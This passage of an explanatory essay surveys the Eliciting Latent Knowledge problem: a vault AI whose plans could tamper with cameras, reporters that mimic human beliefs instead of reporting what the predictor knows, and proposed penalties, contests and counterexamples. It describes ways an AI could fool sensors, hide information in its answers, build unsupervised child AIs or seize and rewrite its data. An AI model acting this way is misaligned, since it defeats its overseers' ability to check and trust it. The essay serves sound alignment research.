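Mo and Sinopoli show that operators can make this trade deliberately. At a fixed false-alarm rate, their method guarantees a chosen probability of detection if the operator accepts slower detection or worse control of the plant. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to plants whose exact behaviour the engineers don't know. Its algorithm learns this behaviour during operation, and the signal it designs provably converges to the best one.

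These guarantees depend on what the attacker does. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) found that the original scheme only catches attackers who don't try to learn how the plant behaves. According to *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems*, earlier designs also assumed that the attacker wouldn't use live access to the plant's communications to compose convincing false readings. The paper proposes a signal and detector that are more robust against an attacker who does.

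A second family of methods makes fewer assumptions about the attack. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes how actuators can use random signals to detect sensors that misreport their measurements, and then stop relying on them. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) explains that the statistical tests detect particular attacks with a certain error rate, while dynamic watermarking ensures that an attack can escape detection only if the distortion it adds has zero average power, meaning its average squared size shrinks to zero over time.

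Both families work only if the actuators can be trusted, but the SmartVault's planner operates them. The lamp would therefore need a controller the planner cannot reach, and its pattern would have to stay secret until the plan was fixed. Before a plan runs, the owner could give the predictor a sample pattern and check whether the predicted footage follows it. A plan that plays back old footage would fail this test, but one that replaces the diamond with a glass copy would pass, because the glass brightens and darkens with the lamp just as the diamond does.

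### Cameras that sign their footage

A camera can also sign its recordings. The maker stores a secret key in the camera, which uses the key to produce a signature for each file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. The method assumes that the key stays secret and that both the camera's software and the viewer's checking software are sound.

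Signing footage protects the file from tampering, but not the scene in front of the lens. If a robber holds a photograph of the diamond up to the camera, the recording will still have a valid signature. An old recording will also pass the check unless the signature covers the time or a fresh random number from the viewer.

| Tampering | Second camera nearby | Random lamp | Signature with the time |
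|---|---|---|---|
| Sends last night's recording down the cable | Exposes it, unless the plan replays both feeds | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Puts a photograph over one lens | Exposes it | Usually exposes it | Misses it |
| Puts a display that adjusts to the lamp over one lens | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Puts a glass copy on the pedestal | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* proposed putting a secret inside the diamond. A tag in the stone would draw power from incoming light and answer a continuous stream of laser signals, proving that it holds the secret without revealing it. A high-speed camera would read the answers. To fake the footage, a thief would have to move the tag, extract its secret or redirect its signals between two frames.

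The reply was that cryptographic hardware of this kind might plausibly protect sensors even against attackers far more capable than people. The weak point is attaching the tag. Hardware that is supposed to destroy its secret when something goes wrong needs sensors that can detect the problem. It's also unclear whether the idea would help with anything less simple than a diamond in a vault, since nobody knows how to attach a tag to the fact that people are safe and well.

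### Whether hardening is enough in practice

The remedies don't have to stop every attack if tampering is harder than doing the task. The Alignment Research Center gives reasons to think people could keep it harder. People could install many redundant sensors and hire others to attack them. It's also hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. Friendly AI systems could help design the defences, so the systems that choose plans using opaque predictors would be competing against all the other AI systems rather than against people.

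The owner could also reject a plan for any oddity that it could have avoided, because the sensors only need to show whether a record might be the result of tampering, not what happened. In the example of the million plans, the owner could throw out 99% of the honest plans by mistake and still have 100 left. But the harder the task, the more likely this strictness is to leave no honest plans. Against the more skilled robber, where only ten plans protect the diamond, it would usually leave none.

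Many dangerous plans also work by building or recruiting an outside agent to do the tampering. People could watch the system's actions for signs of this, even if they can't follow everything else it does.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to use many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. They call the success of such a defence "at best an empirical contingency" because it may fail once systems become sophisticated enough. They also think it is dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

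The later post adds two objections. First, the predictor in practice learns to forecast whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, so an AI system that seized control could rewrite the dataset afterwards, however sturdy the cameras were. Second, if only the balance of physical power keeps the most capable AI systems from tampering, a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset that balance. Repeated hardening may also hide the danger, since the systems could work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically.

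Both positions could be right about different systems. Today's planners search far less thoroughly than the imaginary one, and when the search is limited, even the imperfect second sensor in the example makes the diamond much more likely to stay safe. But every sensor added after an alarm removes only the kinds of tampering that somebody noticed.

The Alignment Research Center also considers the more modest aim of hardening the sensors until nobody could tamper with them by accident. Random actions would then almost never tamper with them successfully, and neither would competent plans that weren't aimed at the sensors. A planner could still find a way to tamper by searching for one, or by building an outside agent to search for one. The owner would therefore have to recognise when the planner is deliberately working towards tampering, which no sensor in the vault can measure.

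## Asking the predictor what its footage leaves out

Predicted footage of a photograph in front of the lens looks the same as predicted footage of a safe diamond. But if the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen because a mechanical arm will raise a photograph, then the arm and the photograph probably appear in its calculations, even though the owner receives only the video. Information that the predictor uses but doesn't show in its output is called *latent knowledge*. Christiano and colleagues want to obtain it by training the model to answer questions. They assume that accurate forecasts require such knowledge, which may not be true of every predictor.

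The questions can be simple. If the owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and learns that it isn't, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the thief took it. A plan would then no longer get a good rating by fooling the camera.

### Two reporters that give the same answers in training

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, producing an internal state *z*, and then turns *z* into video. Engineers attach the reporter to *z*, so it answers questions from the same state that produces the video.

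To train the reporter, the engineers let a weak AI system operate the vault with plans that people can follow. Some of these plans tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. People watch what happens and answer questions about it, and the engineers adjust the reporter until it gives the same answers. The engineers can't do this for the plans that matter most, because people would often answer wrongly, so they have to hope that the reporter will still be right about those plans after training on easier ones.

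Christiano and colleagues test that hope on paper by imagining that the predictor and the viewer both reason with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables with probabilities and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The two nets can have very different variables. The viewer may have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

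A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the viewer's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the viewer's locations it is in. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted footage and the plan, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. In symbols:

- Direct translator: answer = D(*z*)
- Human simulator: answer = B(*ô*, *a*)

Here D is the dictionary between the two nets, and B is the belief a person would form from the footage *ô* and the plan *a*. Training could produce either reporter, since the predictor computes *ô* from *z*. The two reporters agree whenever people can tell what happened, which is supposed to be true of every training example.

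A human simulator would not help the owner, because its answers depend only on the footage and the plan. An attentive viewer could work out the same answers, and the planner would still gain by fooling the viewer.

### A theft behind a faked picture

An invented example shows how differently the two reporters behave. Suppose a viewer believes that a thief takes the diamond on 10% of nights, and that 1% of thefts include a perfectly faked camera picture. The other thefts leave a bare pedestal in view. If the viewer is right about these rates, 10,000 nights would look like this:

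| What happens | Nights | Footage | Viewer's label | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 9,000 | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Theft, camera untouched | 990 | Bare pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| Theft, faked picture | 10 | Diamond | Safe | Gone |

The footage shows a diamond on 9,010 nights, but on 10 of those the diamond is gone. A viewer who sees the diamond should therefore put the chance of theft at 10 in 9,010, or about 0.1%. The human simulator reports this 0.1% on all 9,010 nights, including the 10 on which the predictor has inferred that someone altered the camera. The direct translator reports almost no chance of theft on 9,000 of the nights and near certainty on the other 10.

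If the training data includes those ten nights with the viewer's labels, training will favour the human simulator, because it matches every label, while the labels count ten of the direct translator's answers as mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point about language models. If people mark answers as right or wrong and make one error, the rule that fits all the marks is to say what the markers believe. If engineers remove the ten nights, both reporters fit the data perfectly, and the labels don't determine which one training will produce.

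Also, the 0.1% figure is for ordinary nights. In the earlier example of a million plans, the top-rated plan always tampers with the camera. If the viewer doesn't account for the search, the human simulator would still give that plan a 0.1% chance of theft.

Christiano and colleagues think engineers could get labelling errors low enough. They suggest counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better, training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, engineers could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the example. Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels for most of their work, because the human simulator is a danger even then.

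### Labels from someone who knows more than the viewer

One way to separate the reporters is to have a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then provide the labels by saying what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer will answer incorrectly, and training will penalise it.

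Training could still produce a better human simulator, one that reasons like an observer who checks all 100 flaws. This simulator would match the operator's labels whenever the predictor modelled the trick correctly, and when the predictor didn't, the direct translator would be wrong too. Later, the vault's AI system might use a fact about transistors that no person knows to corrupt the computer's memory with harmless-looking commands. The improved simulator would miss this attack, which no operator could have planned and labelled.

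The owner could try to close the gap by having AI assistants teach people more about the world. Proposals for training such assistants break a hard question into smaller ones until a person can check each piece. Christiano and colleagues grant that these assistants would be honest and work as well as possible, but they object to the amount of computation required. They want a method that takes only a little more computation than training the vault's system without safeguards, since otherwise people who skipped the safeguards would have an advantage.

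But teaching people everything that the system has learned could take far more computation than training the system did. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could plausibly take much more computation to train. An owner with limited computation would then get labels based on the best understanding people could reach within that limit, and a reporter could simulate people with that same understanding. Christiano and colleagues present this as a possibility, and they accept that someone might show that people can always learn what a trained model has learned with a similar amount of computation.

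A more speculative proposal, *imitative generalization*, has people directly adopt the model that predicts best. The method searches over changes to the viewer's understanding of the world, estimates what a person would predict after each change, and keeps the change that gives the best predictions. People then use the new understanding to run the vault and label what happens.

The model that best predicts the footage might have no variable for the diamond. The search selects for accurate predictions, and the easiest way to make them may be with variables that don't match anything people have a word for. A person using such a model could predict every frame without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

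Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the task hopeless. They imagine aliens handing people the program that simulates our universe and a way to watch it run. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules, but they might need only a few years to match parts of the program to chairs and people, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. Christiano and colleagues still want to explain how people would recognise the right match for any model, because a human simulator would also seem to fit. They call this problem *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things that a model represents as existing.

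### Penalties on the reporter's inner workings

If both reporters fit the labels, engineers can still choose between them by how they produce their answers. They would train the reporter to minimise

label errors + λ × penalty

where λ controls how much the penalty matters. When the label errors are equal, training should favour the reporter with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

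The obvious thing to penalize is complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how a person understands the world, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to the person's. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor grows. Suppose a model of the person takes 1,000,000 numbers to write down, and a dictionary for a small predictor takes 100,000 and grows in proportion to the predictor's size. Once the predictor is more than ten times larger, the penalty favours the human simulator.

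Christiano and colleagues work through a case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. Their imaginary viewers see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks individual cells. To report whether an object is present, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, and a larger pattern takes longer to describe. The viewers' description of how the object behaves grows more slowly, so for large enough objects, a translator that simulates the viewers is simpler than one that reports whether the object is there.

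Penalising computation time may work better. A human simulator has to reason through the viewer's whole net to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, the translator might still be slow, because finding the diamond could mean looking at a great many of them. Which reporter is faster then depends on how hard the training examples are for a simulated person. The engineers would need puzzles that are hard to solve from the footage but easy with the predictor's help. An encrypted message wouldn't work, because neither reporter could decode it. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to collect enough suitable puzzles, but they can't rule it out, and they found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones.

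Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and hours later the screen rips. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches the end of the video, because the rip changes what a person watching will believe. Engineers could therefore penalise a reporter for both its own computation and the computation the predictor used to produce each variable the reporter reads.

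In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. When he tampers with it, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that viewers will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can therefore answer "safe" early if it stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It gets a smaller penalty than a reporter that waits until it can establish whether the diamond is actually safe.

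Engineers could also test whether a reporter works with predictors other than its own. A direct translator depends on details of its predictor, such as whether variable 38 equals variable 187, so it should fail with most others. A human simulator needs only the footage and the plan, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Astral Codex Ten compares the test to secretly playing a Klingon recording for a Chinese translator. If the translator still produces a fluent translation, they must be making it up.

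The proposed penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors that the reporter works with. If a reporter works with only eight predictors, three more bits are enough to identify the one in use. The lower penalty therefore partly offsets the length of a long dictionary, because the dictionary also describes the predictor. But a human simulator can get the same reduction by checking a few of the predictor's variables before each answer and producing nonsense if they don't match a stored description. It then works with only one predictor. The stored description may be short, for example if the predictor applies the same few laws of physics to trillions of atoms.

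### Catching a reporter by its statistics

The last penalty compares answers across many inputs. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a harmless-looking feature of some plans, such as reading one memory address over and over, is really the first step in corrupting the camera. The predictor understands this and the viewer doesn't. For plans with this feature, their estimates are:

| Event | Predictor | Viewer |
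|---|---|---|
| The plan tampers with the camera | 49% | 1% |
| The vault stops the robber | 1% | 1% |
| The diamond looks safe | 50% | 2% |

The human simulator explains the predicted videos, half of which show a safe diamond, as the viewer would. The viewer thinks tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so the simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe, whereas unrelated events with these rates would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a defence 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events.

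The strong negative relationship in the simulator's answers comes from the way a person explains pictures, so engineers could penalise it without knowing what the memory address does. But a more elaborate reporter could start with the simulator's answers, find the relationships that would look suspicious, and adjust the answers to hide them. It would need to know where the viewer's estimates are too high or too low, and a model only twice the size of the viewer's might be enough to find this out. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the viewer's model, this extra work could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some other consistency check might work.

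### Three ideas from the 2022 contest

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the centre had already listed. The judges could therefore award a prize to an idea and also publish a new counterexample to it, as they did for each of the three below.

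#### Raising the screen faster and faster

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that its answers change only a little when the world does. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, plays a film of the untouched vault on it, and then steals the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, which is just short enough to fit between two frames if the camera records 500 frames a second, so the viewer doesn't see the screen go up.

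The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and the diamond is gone after both. A direct translator gives nearly the same answer for both. A human simulator reports a theft for the first nine attempts and a safe diamond for the tenth. Engineers could look for pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal states are very close and penalise any reporter that gives very different answers for the two.

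This works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. A predictor might store what it has worked out as a list of sentences, and adding the word "not" to one of them would reverse that sentence's meaning while barely changing the state. The direct translator's answer ought to change sharply then, and the penalty would count against it. Engineers could try to make the predictor represent the world more smoothly, but outcomes in the world can also change abruptly. A tiny change in a ball's momentum can decide which side of a ridge it rolls down, and so where it is a few seconds later.

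#### Making the answers useful to a second AI

The most popular prize-winning approach rewards a reporter when its answers help another AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers are useful to the second system because they differ between a vault with a safe diamond and one with a faked picture, whereas a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases.

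Rewarding answers simply for varying would not work, because a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state to pick at random among the stories that fit the footage. Training the reporter to be useful to a second AI system with limited computing power would discourage this, since that system would find random answers hard to use. But the reporter might learn to send the information in code. If it can phrase each answer in two equivalent ways, 20 answers can carry 20 bits of hidden information, enough to pick out one possibility in about a million, whatever the answers mean to a human reader. The Alignment Research Center gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this kind of code could defeat.

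Better versions restrict the answers to a few fixed options and require them to be consistent with each other. The judges' counterexample uses facts that the footage doesn't settle. A reporter could describe events on the far side of the moon in whatever way best encodes the predictor's state, and no other answer would contradict it. Engineers could leave out questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the footage always leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter might use its answer to that question as part of its code. The judges considered it an additional pessimistic assumption that the reporter could do this, since such a code might be too hard to compute, so they awarded prizes to these proposals.

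#### Training reporters alongside stronger and stronger predictors

Other winners, including Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalize the difference between each reporter and the previous one, rather than each reporter's total complexity. Direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions about a very weak predictor, so the series could start with an honest reporter and update it slightly for each new predictor.

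In the complexity example, the dictionary takes 100,000 numbers for the smallest predictor, and a penalty on its total length favours the human simulator once the predictor is ten times larger. If each predictor is instead 10% larger than the one before and the penalty counts only new numbers, the translator needs 10,000 at the first step, while switching to the human simulator takes 1,000,000. Switching doesn't take fewer new numbers until the predictor is 100 times its original size, or 1,000 times if the steps are 1%.

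But a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it could start by tracking single cells and later learn to track whole moving shapes. It can introduce the new method gradually by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one a tiny weight at first. The translator can't change gradually, because it needs a complete dictionary for the new method before it can translate any of it. If that dictionary takes more than 1,000,000 numbers, simulating the viewer takes fewer numbers for that part. The likely result is a mixed reporter, which honestly reports what the predictor works out in the old way and repeats a person's beliefs about the rest.

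The Alignment Research Center relates this proposal to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system that learns to be honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates. The counterexample shows how that could fail, but not that real predictors acquire new methods this way.

Other entrants suggested training the reporter in simulated vaults, where engineers know where the diamond is. The judges doubted that anyone could build enough realistic simulations. If engineers trained the predictor on both simulations and the real world, a reporter might accurately translate the predictor's internal state in the simulations but elsewhere give the answers a person watching the footage would give.

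### Many reporters, any of which can raise the alarm

Christiano and colleagues also describe what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI system and little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

There is an argument for trusting a single reporter that raises an alarm, even when most of the others don't. All the reporters do well on the training examples, so if they disagree about a new plan, the most likely explanation is that some are copying what a person would believe. A reporter that describes tampering no person would have noticed is probably not doing this. The argument fails if engineers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

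The reporters should differ in as many ways as possible. Christiano and colleagues would vary the penalties, network designs and training methods. They would train some reporters on very careful labels, and others on the hardest cases that people could label with help from AI assistants. They would also keep some data from the predictor, so that it could not be sure what the people checking it knew.

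Suppose each of ten reporters has a 30% chance of being a direct translator. If these chances were independent, at least one would be a direct translator 97% of the time. But they could all fail for the same reason, such as a predictor so large that simulating a viewer is always easier than translating directly. Using more reporters also produces more false alarms. If each reporter wrongly flags 2% of honest plans, independently of the others, and the owner rejects every flagged plan, the owner loses about 18% of the honest ones. This matters little when 10,000 plans protect the diamond. Against the more skilled robber from earlier, about eight of the ten honest plans would remain.

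An additional camera catches only some kinds of tampering, but a direct translator would expose any kind, as long as the predictor had worked it out and people could understand it. If all the reporters were human simulators, a plan that fooled the best of them would pass every check.

Several contest entrants suggested the opposite rule, keeping the reporters that agree with most of the others. The Alignment Research Center replied that this could only help if the group already included direct translators, and that getting even one would solve most of the problem. If training tends to produce human simulators, they would form the majority, and a rule based on agreement would remove any direct translators.

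Christiano and colleagues thought their practical plan might work for ontology identification, but would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or planning while they run. Such a model may build a smaller model inside itself, which would need its own reporter. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### The odds, and where the work went next

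In the 2021 report, Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year and a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. By April 2022 his co-author Mark Xu, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of a complete solution at "maybe 1/3rd". Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had revealed no fundamental obstacle.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more pessimistic about the approach. Astral Codex Ten quotes his argument that an AI system's abilities might grow suddenly, through reasoning rather than the gradual adjustments of training. He compares the reporter to a brain scanner that researchers have improved throughout the evolution of mammals. The scanner can decode what a primate sees, but it can't read the language and abstract mathematics that primates then invent. A reporter that kept up would have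 to be very capable itself, and people would need a way to keep it honest.

The contest's series of reporters failed against new prediction methods, which is a similar difficulty. Soares's version of the difficulty depends on how quickly an AI's abilities grow, and a reporter that failed later might still be useful before then.

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the 2021 report as a survey of approaches that the centre has moved away from. The centre now aims to make models behave as intended even on unusual or hostile inputs, and hopes to do this by explaining how networks produce their outputs.

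This grew out of the idea that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021, though they admitted it was vague. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11, and both reporters' answers will usually fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor's variables for the two moments are strongly linked. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If engineers could trace the reason for the consistency, they could tell the reporters apart, but nobody had a precise definition of a "reason".

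By 2025 the centre had turned to a narrower, more easily measured goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as estimating properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often a given result occurs. If a catastrophic output occurs once in a billion inputs, sampling takes about a billion runs on average to find one. The centre hopes that a description of the network's structure could give the probability with less computation.

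Whether anyone can find such descriptions is still in dispute. David Matolcsi published three posts in 2025 about obstacles to the centre's plans, and one of them, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, also gives an argument in the plan's favour, based on how networks learn physics. A network can't memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall, but training finds general rules even though nobody tells the network when to look for them. Matolcsi suggests that a good way of scoring explanations might likewise balance their length against what they explain.

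In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's returning executive director commits the next six months to finding explanations of how networks work and using them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour, and calls this "an ambitious bet". The original problem also remains open outside the centre. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic looked for alignment problems that AI systems could work on automatically. They chose problems such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist, and gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise.

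## Whether the predictor has to know what really happened

A reporter can only pass on what the predictor has worked out. Questioning the predictor therefore assumes that it could not forecast tampered footage correctly without knowing about the tampering. If that assumption is false, even a direct translator could tell the owner that a stolen diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must know what really happened because its forecasts are accurate. Suppose the camera stops showing the room partway through a complicated plan, and the predictor still forecasts every frame correctly. If it had missed the tampering, it would have kept forecasting the real room, and its frames would have been wrong from then on.

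This is a good reason to think the predictor has registered the tampering. It is a much weaker reason to think the predictor has kept track of the diamond, because the diamond's location no longer affects the footage after the tampering.

### When a model counts as knowing something

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they don't expect to have one until someone solves the problem. Their working standard for the game between builder and breaker is that, to defeat a proposal, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. A model that can predict what people would say about diamonds and rooms understands the question. The best sign of knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event didn't happen.

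They also list seven features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. The table applies the list to an invented plan in which the owner's screen shows a recording of the quiet room while a robber takes the diamond.

| Feature | "Does the screen show the room?" | "Is the diamond in the vault?" |
|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world | Yes | Yes |
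| The right and wrong answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has visible effects that people roughly understand | Yes | Yes |
| The model understands how people use the words, and answers correctly when people can tell | Yes | Yes |
| The best forecast depends on the fact | Yes | Only while the camera works |
| Something in the model's computation tracks the fact, and this improves its forecasts | Yes | Only while the camera works |
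| The same tracking makes the forecast better in this particular case | Yes, because a working camera would have shown the robber | No, because the frames are the same wherever the diamond is |

By this standard, the predictor knows that the screen is not showing the room, but it may not know where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues don't treat the seven features as a definition. They have no way to test whether an arbitrary model has them, and a builder could still argue that a model with all of them didn't really know. People settle such disputes by judgement. This hasn't mattered much so far, because every proposal they examined fails in cases that leave little room for argument. For example, the human simulator gives wrong answers even to simple questions about things the predictor plainly understands.

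### A plan that shows the sensors a night of inaction

*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, gives a counterexample based on the difference between the two questions. In it, a plan tampers with every sensor in a way the sensors can't reveal, and feeds them the data they would have recorded if the system had done nothing. The post calls this "going into the matrix". After that, anything can happen without showing up in the data, as long as it doesn't undo the tampering.

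A thorough predictor would simulate both the real room and the imaginary one that the sensors now report. But the real room will never affect the footage again, so a simpler predictor could stop tracking the real diamond and use the same variable for the imaginary one, which behaves exactly as a real diamond would on a night when no action is taken. Its forecasts would be just as accurate and take less computation.

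The direct translator then has only one diamond to report on:

| Plan | Real diamond | Diamond in the lazy predictor's model | "Is the diamond in the vault?" | "Have the sensors been tampered with?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing on a quiet night | In the vault | In the vault | Yes | No |
| Falsify the sensors, leave the diamond | In the vault | In the vault | Yes | Yes |
| Falsify the sensors, give the diamond away | Gone | In the vault | Yes | Yes |

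Such a predictor is possible and accurate, and it takes slightly less compute to run, so a method that has to work in the worst case must allow for it. The post doesn't claim that real predictors are likely to work this way.

The planner would gain from this plan only on a night when a robber came, and the false footage would then have to show what the camera would have recorded if no robber had come. The same shortcut works, because the predictor only has to simulate a night without a robber.

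The last column of the table contains the remedy. The predictor can safely take the shortcut only if the sensors stay cut off, so it has to work out that they will. An owner who asks about tampering can therefore reject the plan without knowing where the diamond went. Christiano and colleagues had suggested asking whether the video shows what is really happening in the room, as well as asking about the diamond. The plan shows that the choice of questions matters, but it does not refute their basic proposal.

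The post then describes plans for which it is harder to ask about tampering, because the system builds a "child" AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't forecast what the child will do, but it can forecast that the sensors will show nothing happening that night, whatever the child does. The post compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his next move but can predict that you will lose.

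A lazy predictor might stop tracking the real world once the child AI exists, without working out whether anyone has falsified the sensors. The translator might then report that nobody had, though the post makes this claim with less confidence. To find the problem, the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. In each case some question exposes the problem, but the post raises the concern that the list of necessary questions may be long and that nobody would know when it was complete.

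An owner could reduce the danger by rejecting plans when the translator is uncertain. If the predictor hasn't worked out whether the child tampers with the sensors, an honest translator should express uncertainty instead of saying that all is well. But the owner would also reject good plans whose effects the predictor never had a reason to work out.

### What the planner may know

A reader replied in the comments that eliciting latent knowledge is only meant to give answers as good as the model's knowledge allows, and that a system that doesn't know where the diamond went can't use that information to betray its owner. The reader also asked why a system that people could question would build a child AI without applying safety techniques to it.

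The author answered that the planner and the predictor are separate in the original scheme. The planner could be preparing something that the predictor has not worked out, even though the predictor could work it out if its forecasts required it.

The reader had pictured a different design, in which a large shared network does most of the computation and three small parts are attached to it. A predictor forecasts the footage, a planner chooses the actions, and a reporter answers questions. Nearly everything that matters to the choice of actions would then be in the shared network, where the reporter can use it. Engineers could also give the reporter the planner's internal values.

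The reader thought that a completely separate planner would be hopeless in the worst case, because the planner has information about how and why it chose a plan that the predictor lacks. Plagiarism poses a similar problem, since it is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. In theory, the overseer might have to search through every computation that could have produced the plan.

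The author agreed that the counterexamples wouldn't apply if the reporter had access to the planner, and said the post raised a difficulty for settings without that access. The 2021 report doesn't state that this access is required.

Access to the planner helps only if the planner contains the missing information. The SmartVault's brute-force planner lists action sequences and compares their scores, so it contains no reasoning for a reporter to read. With a lazy predictor, no part of the system would represent where the diamond was. This system couldn't scheme to steal the diamond, but the owner could still lose it. The search would favour plans that falsify the sensors whenever those plans scored best, and nothing in the system would protect the diamond after that.

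### Two causes that nobody can efficiently tell apart

The lazy predictor at least registers that someone has cut off the sensors. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers a worse case, where a predictor forecasts both real and faked good outcomes but no efficient procedure could tell whether a particular forecast came from predicting a real outcome or a faked one.

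The question comes from a three-step research plan in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* Researchers would define what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and then check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC considers the last step very difficult but probably possible. Christiano asks whether an efficient check always exists.

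His best example comes from arithmetic. The *Fermat test* checks whether a whole number *n* is prime. It picks a random number *a* below *n*, divides *aⁿ* by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Computers can do this quickly even when *n* is very large.

- With *n* = 7 and *a* = 2, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes.
- With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves 8, so 15 fails.
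- With *n* = 341, which is 11 × 31, *a* = 2 gives a pass, but *a* = 3 leaves 168 and gives a fail.

Every prime passes with every *a*, and trying a second or third *a* exposes most other numbers. The exceptions are the *Carmichael numbers*, which are not prime but pass with every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

A number *n* passes with every *a* if none of its prime factors repeats and, for each prime factor *p*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it for a different reason, the coincidence that 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

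Suppose people noticed that some numbers always pass the test, called them "prime", and used the test as their definition. On random numbers this would work very well, since there are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers. But if they searched for a "prime" above 2 that is one more than a perfect cube, they could never find a real prime, because *k*³ + 1 equals (*k* + 1)(*k*² − *k* + 1). The smallest number the search could return is 1,729, which is 12³ + 1 and 7 × 13 × 19. It is a Carmichael number, so it passes with every *a*.

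In the vault, a number that passes the test corresponds to footage of a diamond on its pedestal. A prime corresponds to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. The demand for a cube corresponds to a task so hard that no honest plan can do it. The predictor would forecast good footage whether the diamond was there or the cameras had been tampered with, and Christiano writes that in some sense it "doesn't know" which case it is in and couldn't say even if it wanted to.

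### How likely this is

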